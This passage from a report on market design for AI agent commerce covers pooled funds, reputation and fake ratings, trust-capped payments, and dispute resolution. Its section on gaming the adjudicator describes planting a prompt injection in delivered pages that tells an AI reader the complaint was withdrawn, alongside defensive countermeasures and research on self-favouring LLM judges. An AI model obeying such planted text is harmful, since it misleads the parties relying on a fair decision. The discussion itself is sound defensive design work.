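The closest existing design for agents is a bank rather than a clearing house. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which agents draw on a shared pool of money and pay each other by changing account balances. In simulations, it needed 52% to 77% less idle money than giving each agent its own wallet. The paper also shows when these savings disappear, but the design doesn't guarantee that anyone delivers.

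Pooling locks up less money because agents rarely all need it at once. If each of 100 agents keeps a $60 buffer, they set aside $6,000 in total. If their needs are independent, a shared buffer of roughly $600 gives similar protection. But if all 100 run on the same model and need money at the same moment, the pool needs the full $6,000.

A pool can also run out of cash while its assets still look sound on paper. In April 2026, after an attack on another project, 99.87% of the dollar tokens in a large lending pool on the platform Aave were out on loan, and depositors with $1.89 billion in the pool couldn't withdraw for four days. Automated depositors could make such a run much faster. If a pool has $90 for every $100 it owes and pays in full on request, the first agents to ask get all their money and leave nothing for the last, so every agent should ask immediately. Xiang and colleagues' design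 would instead pay everyone 90 cents for each dollar owed. This removes the reason to rush, but only once the accounts show the loss.

A clearing house concentrates risk in the same way. It protects members from one another's failures, but if it fails itself, every deal it guarantees is in doubt. Even a solvent clearing house can spread financial trouble, because after a sharp price move it demands cash from everyone on the losing side at once, and they may have to sell assets to raise it.

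Agent payments already depend heavily on a few intermediaries. Ling, Chen and colleagues found that a single settlement system handled payments for 195 of 263 active merchants on Base. If that system also guaranteed trades, its failure would leave debts to merchants unpaid as well as delay payments. An operator that does need a clearing house should therefore keep it separate from the system that moves the money. It should also set margins high enough to cover many agents failing at once.

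## Keep records of conduct that cannot be bought or shed

Escrow protects one job at a time, and only as well as the evaluator can judge the work. A record of past conduct gives the translation firm a broader reason to be careful, because a bad job can drive away future customers, but only if the firm cannot discard the record.

### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

Where new names are easy to get, an agent can shed a bad record by taking a new one, which is called whitewashing. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled how this affects cooperation in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Traders in their model meet at random, sometimes make honest mistakes, and can change their names whenever they like.

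Suppose the translation firm earns $200 on a careful job and $400 if it sends worthless pages and gets away with it. If customers treat a new name as well as an old one, the firm can cheat, change its name and lose nothing. Customers can prevent this by treating new names worse, for example by paying $50 less for each of the first five jobs. Cheating then earns the firm an extra $200 but costs it $250 under its new name. But an honest newcomer also loses $250, because customers can't tell it from a cheat that has changed its name.

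Friedman and Resnick use "paying dues" to mean that newcomers accept worse treatment until they build a good record. They proved that no other stable arrangement in their model sustains much more cooperation. An entry fee can replace the dues, but it keeps out honest sellers who expect to earn less than the fee. They also suggested giving each person one free, irreplaceable name and using cryptography to hide whose it is. For AI agents, the name would have to identify the firm rather than one copy of its software. Even then, the firm could get another name by registering a second company, so a new name would cost about as much as a new company.

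### How a good reputation makes theft more profitable

Reputation has another weakness, which affects established sellers more than new ones. Gatta and colleagues model an agent whose record consists of how good its ratings are and how much evidence supports them. A better or longer record brings in more business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money customers have entrusted to it. If it steals, it has to start again with a poor record.

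Looking at one period alone, theft pays better than honest work if

[θ − f − s(1 − a)]v − k > 0

- v is the money that customers entrust to the agent in that period.
- θ is the share of v that the agent can steal.
- f is the share of v that it earns as an honest fee.
- s is its stake, as a share of v, which it loses if it steals.
- a is what it costs the agent to lock up each dollar of the stake for the period.
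- k is the fixed cost of starting again.

The stake appears as s(1 − a) because a thief loses all of it, while an honest agent pays only for having it locked up. The condition leaves out the cost of doing good work, so theft can sometimes pay even when the left side is slightly below zero.

A hypothetical translation agency's agent handles $10,000 of customers' money each quarter, passes most of it on to subcontractors and keeps 10%. The agency could instead steal 80% and start again for $500. Without a stake, it would make $7,500 by stealing and $1,000 by working honestly, a difference of $6,500. If locking up a dollar for a quarter costs 5 cents, a stake that the agency forfeits if it steals would have to reach about 68% of the volume, or $6,842, to remove that gain. Theft and honest work would then each bring in $658.

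A smaller agency is easier to deter. If it handled $714 a quarter, the $500 restart cost alone would cancel the gain from theft. At $1,000 a quarter, it would need a stake of 21%. A market that requires the same percentage from every agent will therefore overcharge small agents or fail to deter large ones.

The model also assumes that a thief always loses its stake. If half of all thieves got theirs back, the stake would have to be about $14,400, which is more than the agency handles in a quarter.

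### What future income changes

An agency that steals also gives up the fees it would have earned later. The full model counts these, multiplying income by a discount factor, β, for every period the agent has to wait. If β is 0.95, a dollar next quarter is worth 95 cents now. In the simplest case, where reputations change very slowly, more business makes theft relatively more tempting if

(θ − s)(1 − β) + as > f

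Without a stake, growth makes an agent more trustworthy if the value of earning the fee on each dollar of business forever, f/(1 − β), is greater than what the agent can steal from that dollar, θ. For the agency, a 10-cent fee every quarter is worth $2 today if β is 0.95, far more than the 80 cents it could steal, so growth makes it more trustworthy. If β is 0.8, the fees are worth only 50 cents, and growth makes the agency more dangerous. β is closer to 1 when customers arrive often. An owner who plans to close next month has a β near zero, however good the agency's record is.

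Whether theft is profitable overall also depends on how much business a new name can attract. The table applies the paper's formula to the agency, with no stake and β at 0.95. It assumes that a new name's business stays at its starting level.

| Business a new name gets each quarter | Value of stealing now and then doing whatever pays best | Value of staying honest |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $8,450 | $20,000 |
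| $1,000 | $13,200 | $20,000 |
| $2,000 | $28,400 | $20,000 |

In the last two rows, a thief earns the most by stealing every quarter under a new name. Stealing this way becomes more profitable than honesty once customers trust a new name with about $1,450 a quarter. Customers therefore have to be slow to trust newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick also found.

A good record can also protect an agent that steals if the agent keeps too much of that record afterward. If scores are plain averages, an agent with 1,000 perfect ratings can steal once, receive a zero, and still score 99.9 out of 100. Gatta and colleagues solved their model numerically and found that theft was generally worthwhile in more situations when the agent kept part of its record than when it had to start over. An operator should therefore cut an agent's record back to a newcomer's level after proven fraud, rather than just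 add one bad rating.

Stakes cost money even when nobody cheats. The agency's $6,842 stake would cost it $342 a quarter, about a third of its fee. That makes extra business less valuable, and Gatta and colleagues show that an honest agent then has less reason to invest in the quality that would attract it. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make theft more tempting for agents with a lot of business, although within the model's limits it never makes theft pay where it didn't before. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Paying interest on the stake would reduce its cost to the agent.

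### Ratings that cost less than a cent to fake

Gatta and colleagues leave fake ratings out of their model, but fakes are a serious problem in the main public registry of agents. The registry follows ERC-8004, a standard in use since January 2026 for recording agents' identities and ratings on blockchains. The standard's designers let others decide which reviewers to believe and how to combine their ratings.

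For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, most of which were placeholders. A single template describing a trading agent accounted for 49,187 of the registrations. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that registrations have since passed 550,000.

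Any account can rate an agent, even without having dealt with it, except the accounts of the agent's owner and authorized operators. An owner can get around this by opening another account. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, the median agent would need only one more perfect rating to pass 90.

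To find Sybils, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, and then recalculated the scores without them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
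| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The share of agents with a working service may be even smaller, because the researchers counted every service that a file listed, whether or not it worked.

For agents that still had some ratings left, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. Much of the flagged feedback on BNB Smart Chain was therefore not flattery. Xiong and colleagues think automated accounts were rating large numbers of agents from templates.

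The scores also don't seem to measure anything stable about an agent. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, a high score on one chain barely predicted the score on the other.

### How many of the flagged reviewers are really Sybils

Sharing a source of funds doesn't prove that two reviewers are the same person. The study excluded funding that came through smart contracts, but two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange account could still look linked. A platform may also set up accounts for many customers. One account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If a company pays its users' first transaction fees from a single account, the filter could wrongly flag those users as Sybils.

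The BNB Smart Chain result is especially fragile because it depends on few accounts. One group of 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there. If that group were an honest automated testing service, most of the flagged ratings would count again. But they would still be the opinion of a single tester, and 73% of them were a score of 70.

The filter can also miss Sybils. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then became inactive.

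An operator should not use the registry's scores to decide how much money an agent can handle, even if half the reviewers the filter flagged were honest. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings cited neither a payment nor a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had made no payment of the kind x402 uses during the study period, so they could not have paid for the work through x402.

### Tie ratings to paid work

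Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting a rating only if it refers to a real payment or task. The registry already has an optional field for proof of payment, but it doesn't check what is entered there. The filter flagged 92.6% of the ratings on Base with claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

An operator that runs its own escrow can check much more easily. It knows who paid for a job, whether the work arrived on time and whether the evaluator approved it. These facts belong in the record even if the customer never leaves a rating.

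A real payment can still be a sham, as with the x402 wallets that paid themselves millions of times. A cheat can hire its own second account for $400 and get back everything except the market's fee. With a 2% fee, each fake job costs $8, about 3,000 times as much as a fake rating on Base. The operator should also ignore jobs between accounts owned by the same firm.

That may still not be enough. The agency in the earlier example could gain $6,500 by stealing. At a 2% fee, it could fake $325,000 of business before the fees used up that gain.

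### Use averages that a few fakes cannot move

Capping ratings at 100 stops one absurd number from destroying a score, but not a large number of perfect ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, raising the average to a target t takes

n(t − m)/(100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 60 needs 30 fakes to reach 90.

Xiong and colleagues suggest using a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme ratings. A median protects well against a few extreme ratings, but it offers no protection once most ratings are fake. If the agent's ten honest ratings are all 60, 11 fake ratings of 100 raise its median to 100. In this case, it takes fewer fakes to manipulate the median than the capped average. On Base, where flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings, a median would mostly reflect those reviewers' ratings.

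The operator therefore has to limit how much each reviewer counts before it chooses how to average the ratings. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Counting each firm once per seller would stop repeat ratings from adding weight, and would also make extra accounts useless if the operator knows which firm owns them. If the operator doesn't know, it could treat accounts with the same source of funds as one reviewer. Some honest people would then share a vote, but that does less harm than banning them.

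### Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise

A rating that helps a seller win $20 jobs needs less protection than one that helps it win $10,000 jobs. Xiong and colleagues propose two ways to make ratings more expensive to influence. A reviewer could put down a deposit, which it would lose if someone successfully disputed the rating. Or the market could weight ratings by how much the reviewer had paid, so that a rating from a customer who paid $400 would count 100 times as much as one from a customer who paid $4.

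Deposits would probably discourage honest customers, who gain little from leaving a review. Weighting reviews by payment costs them nothing, but it gives large buyers more power over sellers. A retailer that provides most of a translation firm's income could demand a discount by threatening to leave a bad rating. Capping each buyer's total weight would limit that power.

### Limit how much each agent can lose

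An operator that can't keep out every false rating can still limit what a false reputation is worth. Zhang, Luo and Kate's system, AgentValve, does this with a network of trust links, each with a dollar limit. Suppose the retailer has never used the translation firm but trusts a data company for $500, and the data company trusts the translation firm for $600.

1. The retailer asks to pay the firm $400. The system looks for a chain of links between them with enough unused trust and finds the one through the data company.

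2. The payment goes straight to the firm, and the system reserves $400 on both links. Nobody else can use that trust in the meantime.

3. If the retailer reports good work, the system releases the reserved trust and creates a direct link worth $400 from the retailer to the firm.

4. If the retailer reports bad work, the reserved $400 of trust disappears from both links.

5. If the retailer reports nothing before a deadline, the system releases the trust but creates no new link.

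Any payment from an honest buyer to a cheat has to cross a link from an honest participant to the cheat's group. If those links add up to $800, honest buyers can have at most $800 at risk with that group at any moment. Creating more identities doesn't help the cheat, because all the identities share the same $800. Zhang and colleagues proved this limit and tested it with up to 10,000 Sybils. Under two simpler rules, which added up good feedback from everyone, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold.

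The protection is expensive for newcomers. A new seller can buy its first $400 of trust by paying a nonrefundable $400 fee. A translation firm that earns $200 a job would need two jobs to recover the fee, though it can reuse the trust after each good job. Someone also has to choose the few starting accounts that the system assumes are honest, because the first links have to come from those accounts.

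Many legitimate payments would fail in a young market. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum payments and tried 100 purchases. For 44 of them, the network didn't contain enough trust under any settings, and even the most generous settings allowed only 50 of the 100. In a dense artificial network of 8,192 participants, all 100 could go through, which suggests the system works best after a market has grown.

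Buyers can also abuse the system by filing false complaints, which destroy trust between honest participants. AgentValve limits this damage to a fixed multiple of what the attackers have paid honest sellers. It doesn't stop a buyer from repeatedly tying up trust until the deadline.

The most important gap is that the limit applies only at any one moment, so losses can add up over time. If buyers don't notice bad translations before the deadline, the trust becomes available again. A group with an $800 limit and a one-week deadline could take $800 every week, or $41,600 a year.

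An operator that knows which firm is behind each agent can get much of the benefit by simply capping each firm's unfinished work. Without a stake, the agency's cap would be about $714, the level at which theft is no longer profitable. The operator could raise the cap as the agency completed jobs or increased its stake. It could also keep part of the cap unavailable for new work for some weeks after each job, so that late complaints still count.

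### What to forget

Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite theoretical work in which erasing records sometimes helps. For example, long records can lead customers to keep choosing the same few established agents, leaving good newcomers without work.

Permanent punishment also encourages whitewashing, in which a firm sheds a bad record by taking a new name. A firm will do this as soon as its record is worth less than a blank one, so a market where new names are easy to get cannot leave any firm worse off than a newcomer. If a bad mark fades, the firm has a reason to keep its name and recover.

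An operator can let marks fade by giving each new job a fixed weight in the score. If that weight is 10%, a failed job lowers a perfect score from 100 to 90, and ten good jobs bring it back to about 96.5. This suits late deliveries and honest mistakes but not theft, since a thief could repair its score with ten cheap jobs. The operator should keep proven fraud on the firm's record much longer, and hold the record itself so that agents can't edit it.

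### Whether an agent can sell its record

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the buyer gets its ratings too. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a "market for reputation" but don't say whether it would be a good idea.

The best argument for allowing sales is that they give a retiring owner a reason to stay honest. An owner who plans to leave the agency next month has no future fees to lose, but misconduct could still lower the sale price.

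A thief may pay more for the record than an honest buyer would. The agency's record brings in $10,000 of business a quarter, from which a thief could take $8,000 at once. An honest buyer with a β of 0.95 values the future fees at $20,000 and would outbid the thief, but one with a β of 0.8 values them at only $5,000 and would be outbid.

An operator could allow sales but show customers when the owner last changed. It should also lower the new owner's cap until they have completed some jobs. Firms can avoid the rule by selling the whole company, so the operator should require them to report changes in their own ownership too. A token transfer isn't always a sale, as Nookplot's thousands of transfers show.

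### When the model changes but the name stays

A record may describe software that the agent no longer runs. The translation firm could earn 500 good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one under the same name. The switch could also make the agent less honest, since cheating rates differed widely between models in Gray Swan's tests. ERC-8004 lets owners record a software version, but it can't verify the entry.

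If every update erased the record, firms would put off useful updates or hide them. The operator could instead keep separate records for the firm and for each version of its agent. The firm's record of paying debts and settling complaints has little to do with the model, so it should survive an update. Translation quality depends heavily on the model, so after an update the operator could keep the score but give less weight to the ratings behind it, for example by counting the 500 ratings as 50. The firm's cap would fall for a while, and new ratings would change its score faster.

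Firms would still have a reason to hide a switch to a cheaper model. To catch this, the operator should occasionally hire agents for test jobs that look ordinary and compare the results with their earlier work.

The firm may not know about the change. If a laboratory updates a model that thousands of agents use, all their quality records go out of date on the same day. The operator should then lower the caps of all those agents together.

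## Settle disputes at machine volume

The translation firm should get a bad mark on its record only if it was at fault. Suppose the retailer complains that the 50 pages are unreadable, and the firm replies that they are what the retailer ordered. Someone has to decide who is right, and a market with a million trades a day could produce thousands of disputes like this.

### What a tribunal needs

Both sides have to agree on a forum before a dispute arises, because afterward the side with the weaker case has no reason to agree to one. The market's rules can name the forum, and each agent's mandate should state that its principal accepts that forum.

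Whoever decides the case needs a standard of proof and evidence that neither side could have altered. For a refund, the decision can rest on which account is more likely to be true. Wrongly suspending a firm for fraud does more damage, so a suspension should require stronger evidence.

The tribunal also needs a remedy it can enforce. It can order the escrow to return $400, but it can't recover money that has left the market. The loser needs to be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

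### What the $400 job must leave behind

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a US nonprofit that administers arbitration, in which a private judge makes a decision that courts will enforce. According to the AAA's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, records of agents' deals should show who was behind an action, whom they acted for, what the terms were and how far their authority went. Settling a dispute about the quality of work also requires the work itself.

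| Record | What it helps to settle | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's mandate | Whether its agent could spend $400 | The retailer holds the text, the operator a hash |
| Offers and replies, in order | Whether either agent misled the other | Both sides hold the text, the operator hashes and times |
| Final terms, including the forum | What the firm promised | Both sides hold the text, and the payment record includes a hash |
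| Delivered files | Whether the work matches the terms | Both sides, plus a sealed copy with the escrow holder |
| Payments into and out of escrow | Who paid what, and when | The escrow holder |

The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the company Integra Ledger released in June 2026, uses a hash to identify the final terms. According to the AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms before it commits and checks them against the hash it was quoted. The hash then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the translation firm later produces a different version, anyone can hash it and see that the result doesn't match the record. But nobody can recover lost terms from a hash, so the operator should also store an encrypted copy.

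The retailer doesn't want its spending limit in a shared log, and the firm doesn't want its costs there, even though a single log of everything would be simpler. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) worked through one commercial case between two firms' agents and found that confidentiality determined what a shared record could contain. The record must also link each check to the version it covered. If the firm cuts its offer from 50 pages to 45 after the retailer's agent has approved the price, the log should show that the approval was for 50 pages.

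Even a perfect log proves only what it records, and a signed order may not match what the buyer wanted, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) also notes. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) propose a system for deciding whether an agent met its obligation. The parties state the acceptance criteria in advance, and any significant payment requires evidence of at least an agreed grade. For the translation, the minimum could be an independent reader's report on ten randomly chosen pages, so the firm's own quality score would not be enough.

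### Judges without police

Private courts can work even if they cannot seize anything. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models the "law merchant", the commercial code that private judges applied in medieval Europe. A merchant at the fairs of Champagne could sell bad cloth and leave before the buyer noticed, and no judge there could seize his goods in another country.

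If every merchant knew how every other merchant had behaved, a boycott would be enough to deter cheating. Milgrom and colleagues argue that keeping everyone informed would cost too much in a large community, and that a judge can make a much smaller amount of information sufficient:

1. Before a trade, a merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other side has any unpaid judgments.

2. If the other side cheats, the merchant can complain, but only if he made that inquiry first.

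3. The judge decides the case and may order the cheat to pay.

4. If the cheat refuses, the judge records an unpaid judgment, and merchants who ask about him later know not to deal honestly with him.

Merchants pay for the inquiry because it gives them the right to complain. Their fees support the judge even when nobody cheats, and their inquiries make the boycott work.

Suppose the translation firm earns an extra $200 by sending worthless pages, and the judge orders it to repay $400. That is enough to remove the gain from cheating if victims reliably complain and win. The firm will pay if it expects that refusing would lose it more than $400 in future profit, or more than two jobs' profit at $200 each. The retailer will complain only if doing so costs less than it expects to recover.

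Some of these conditions are easier for agents to meet. An inquiry costs almost nothing, and the operator's software can make one before every trade. But the record of unpaid judgments must be tied to the firm, not the agent's name, and the operator still needs a stake from firms that may soon close. Milgrom and colleagues also considered a judge who threatens to smear honest traders unless they pay bribes, and found that the system can survive some of these threats. An operator that controls the only record could make the same threat, so an outside body should hear complaints against it.

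Avner Greif described an arrangement that needed no judge. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, relied on agents in distant ports. In Greif's account, they formed a coalition whose members hired only one another, shared news by letter and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. Translation buyers could copy this by sharing a blacklist. The arrangement works best in a small group whose members expect to need one another, and it shuts out honest strangers.

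Historians disagree about whether either system worked without the state. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they argue that the Maghribi traders used the courts and that there is no evidence the coalition existed. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* that less than 1% of the content of the surviving documents concerns legal activity. That doesn't settle the matter, because a court can keep people honest even if they rarely use it. The models show that private judges and boycotts could sustain trade under certain conditions, but they are weak evidence that an agent market can work without public courts.

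### Systems that already handle disputes

eBay is the best-known example of high-volume dispute resolution. Its software asked buyers to choose their problem from a list and suggested standard solutions, and staff stepped in only if that failed. Colin Rule, who directed the work at eBay and PayPal, has reported the figures in the table, which are about a decade old. The estimate for card chargebacks comes from research that the consultancy Datos Insights did for Mastercard.

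| System | Who decides | Scale or speed |
|---|---|---|
| eBay and PayPal | Software first, then staff | Over 60 million disputes a year, about 90% without staff |
| Card chargebacks | Banks, under the card network's rules | About 261 million in 2025; buyers usually have 120 days to complain |
| Kleros | Randomly chosen jurors who have put down deposits | Somewhat over a thousand disputes in its first five years |
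| AAA's AI arbitrator | AI drafts, a human decides | 30–45 days, down from 60–75 |

eBay and the card networks can handle so many cases because they control something the loser needs, such as an account or access to card payments. An agent market's operator has similar power through escrow and admission.

Kleros, a court that runs on a blockchain, draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who deposit more of its tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, and the others lose part of their deposits. An appeal goes to twice as many jurors plus one, so a panel of three becomes seven and then 15. The payments reward jurors for predicting how other jurors will vote. That usually favors the truth when the evidence is plain, but if the evidence is in French, jurors who can't read it may all vote for whichever side looks more professional.

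The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI arbitrator began with construction disputes that two parties could argue entirely on paper. The software summarizes each side's case, the parties check the summaries, and the AI drafts an award that a human arbitrator can edit or rewrite before signing. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reports that early tests were 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper than ordinary arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports later AAA figures that imply a 40–50% reduction in time, so the real saving is uncertain.

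The American Arbitration Association's AI-led arbitration is far too slow and expensive for the translation job. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), filing a claim costs $2,500, more than six times what the retailer paid. The written submissions alone take eight weeks if both sides use all the time allowed. The association can also remove a case that involves more than two parties, which would leave out the computing agent.

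Several proposals from 2026 directly address disputes between agents, though they are specifications rather than trials. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) defines messages and stages for contesting a deal between agents. In *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, Kotecha promises decisions within days and cryptographically signed awards. A signature can show who issued an award, but the parties' consent and the law determine whether it is binding. For large numbers of small deals, the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* guidance recommends checking delivery before payment settles, because a dispute afterward costs more than it is worth.

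### A procedure in three stages

An operator could combine these ideas as follows.

1. Fixed rules settle whatever a program can check. If the files never arrived, the retailer gets a full refund. If 45 of 50 pages arrived, it gets $40 back.

2. An AI adjudicator handles the rest. It reads the agreed terms, the evidence and one reply from each side, then gives a short reasoned decision. It can award part of the price, and it passes a case to a person if it is unsure.

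3. A human hears appeals and the cases that the adjudicator passed on. The human can look at the evidence afresh and not just at the adjudicator's reasons.

Suppose agents make one million trades a day and dispute 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If the first two stages settle 95% of these disputes, people have to decide the remaining 250. At 30 minutes each, that takes 125 hours of work a day, or about 21 reviewers who each spend six hours on cases.

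At $60 an hour, human review would cost $7,500 a day, which is $30 per case or 0.75 cents per trade. That charge would be negligible on a $400 job, but it would add 15% to a typical x402 payment of five cents. The operator should charge a percentage of the price instead and leave disputes over the smallest payments to the automatic stages.

The workload is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | Human hours a day |
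|---|---|
| 0.5% disputed, 95% settled automatically | 125 |
| 0.5% disputed, 90% settled automatically, as at eBay | 250 |
| 2% disputed, 95% settled automatically | 500 |
| 2% disputed, 90% settled automatically | 1,000 |

Even the most favorable row assumes more than 1.8 million disputes a year. The AAA handles over 500,000 cases of all kinds a year, according to BriefGlance's *American Arbitration Association Rides AI Wave After Century of Dispute Resolution*.

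The number of disputes can also rise far above the average. If a faulty model update multiplies disputes by ten for one day, people will have 1,250 hours of cases to decide. A team that can work 150 hours a day would need another 44 days to clear the backlog while keeping up with its normal load. Reid and colleagues warn that in systems with many agents, oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. When thousands of disputes have the same cause, the operator should have people decide a few representative cases and apply the result to the rest.

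### How parties can game the adjudicator

The translation firm controls much of what the adjudicator reads. It could hide a prompt injection in the delivered pages, such as a note telling any AI reader that the retailer has withdrawn its complaint. To limit the damage, the operator can have one model extract facts from the files and another decide the case from those facts alone. Ordinary code should carry out the decision and transfer no more than the amount in dispute. The operator can also run the case again with the parties' names and the order of their arguments swapped. If the result changes, a person should decide. None of these steps reliably stops an injection that changes the extracted facts.

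An adjudicator that runs on the same model as one of the parties is a problem even if nobody attacks it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models including GPT-4 rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. These models are old, but newer ones could have the same bias. A shared model may also miss the translation errors it tends to make. A party that knows which model will judge it can privately test a thousand versions of its argument on that model and submit the one that works best.

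After both sides have submitted their evidence, the operator should therefore choose the adjudicator at random from several models that neither side has declared using. Since it can't fully verify those declarations, it should also have people review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

Automated claims are another danger, because an agent can dispute every purchase at almost no cost. Suppose the adjudicator grants 2% of false claims. A false claim for $400 is then worth $8 on average. If the claimant must put down a $10 deposit and loses it when the claim fails, false claims lose money on average. An honest retailer with a 90% chance of winning a $400 claim would, on average, lose $1 of the deposit and recover $360.

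The size of the deposit depends on how accurate the adjudicator is. If it granted 20% of false claims, the deposit would have to exceed $100, and many honest victims would not file. Victims rarely complained in Ng and Shen's simulated court, where they paid a fee and risked a fine. Appeals need a deposit too, because losing agents might otherwise appeal every time, and 5,000 appeals a day would take 2,500 hours.

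### When the money has already moved on

Suppose the retailer wins its refund after the translation firm has paid the computing agent $60. If the computing worked properly, the computing agent's owner should keep the money and the translation firm should bear the loss. Otherwise no subcontractor could safely spend what it earned, because it might have to return the money over a dispute it had no part in.

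If faulty computing ruined the translation, the firm needs its own claim against the computing agent. The reversal window, the period in which a tribunal can still take money back, should stay open a few days longer for the firm's claim than for the retailer's. If both have the same 14 days, the retailer could complain in the last hour and leave the firm no time to pass the claim on. Both cases should use the same evidence and, if possible, the same adjudicator.

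Long dispute windows protect buyers but tie up sellers' money. If the escrow held every payment for 14 days, a firm that completes one $400 job a day would have $5,600 locked up. Holding back only $60 of each payment would reduce that to $840. If a buyer was awarded more than $60, the tribunal could recover the rest from the firm's stake or by barring the firm from new work until it pays.

### When a court has to enforce the decision

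Most decisions will need no court, because the operator already holds the money. A court matters when the firm owes more than the operator can collect. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, requires courts in over 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. For example, a court can refuse if the losing side had no proper notice of the case or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. If the operator sends notice only to the translation agent, a court may refuse to enforce the award, because the firm may have shut that agent down and never learned of the claim.

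It is also doubtful that a decision made entirely by AI counts as an arbitral award. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, considers enforcement under US federal law questionable unless a human signs off. On April 22, 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which AI had invented every legal citation. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the court allowed arbitrators to use AI for assistance but not to hand the decision over to it.

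Starting January 1, 2027, California will go further and bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an earlier draft of the bill that arbitrations based in the state could not use the AAA's AI arbitrator. Federal arbitration law may limit how far states can restrict AI, so courts could still narrow the rule.

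An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by treating the AI adjudicator's decision as a contractual instruction to the escrow, and reserving formal arbitration for larger claims decided by a human. The human has to actually make the decision, though, and a reviewer who approves 50 AI drafts an hour has arguably delegated it. The operator could sometimes have reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the draft, then compare the two.

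Consumers often have rights that the retailer, as a business, lacks. In the European Union, a consumer who agrees to an out-of-court procedure before a dispute arises isn't bound by that agreement if it would take away the right to sue. British law treats an arbitration clause as unfair to a consumer if the claim is for £5,000 or less. American courts are much more willing to enforce such clauses. A market that also serves consumers' agents should therefore bind the operator and the seller to the result but leave the consumer free to reject it and go to court.

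## Set trading rules that do not reward speed, manipulation or collusion

A tribunal can enforce a deal, but it can't help a retailer that agreed to pay too much. Prices depend partly on the operator's rules for how agents find each other and make offers.

### Four ways to match buyers and sellers

| Method | How it works | What it suits | Main weakness among agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bargaining | Agents message each other and settle terms case by case | Custom work, such as the translation | Favors fast or persuasive agents |
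| Posted prices | Sellers name prices, and buyers take them or leave them | Small, frequent purchases, such as $1 blocks of computing | Sellers can watch and match one another's prices |
| Continuous order book | A program matches offers for identical units as soon as two fit | Heavily traded standard goods | Rewards tiny differences in speed |
| Periodic auction | A program collects offers for a fixed time, then matches them all together | Standard goods that can wait | Delay |

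Bargaining is so easy for agents that they may do too much of it. The retailer's agent could negotiate with a thousand translation agents over one job, and 999 of them would waste their effort. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) recommends limiting how often agents can contact sellers and separating tentative offers from binding ones, so that an agent doesn't hire two translators by accident.

### Why the fastest seller wins

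Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of open bargaining. It simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by AI agents. Each customer wanted a restaurant meal or a contractor's services and had a list of requirements, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. An order that missed any of them was worth nothing. The customers' agents had to search, ask businesses for missing details and choose a proposal to pay for. The researchers measured welfare as the value of the orders to the customers minus what they paid.

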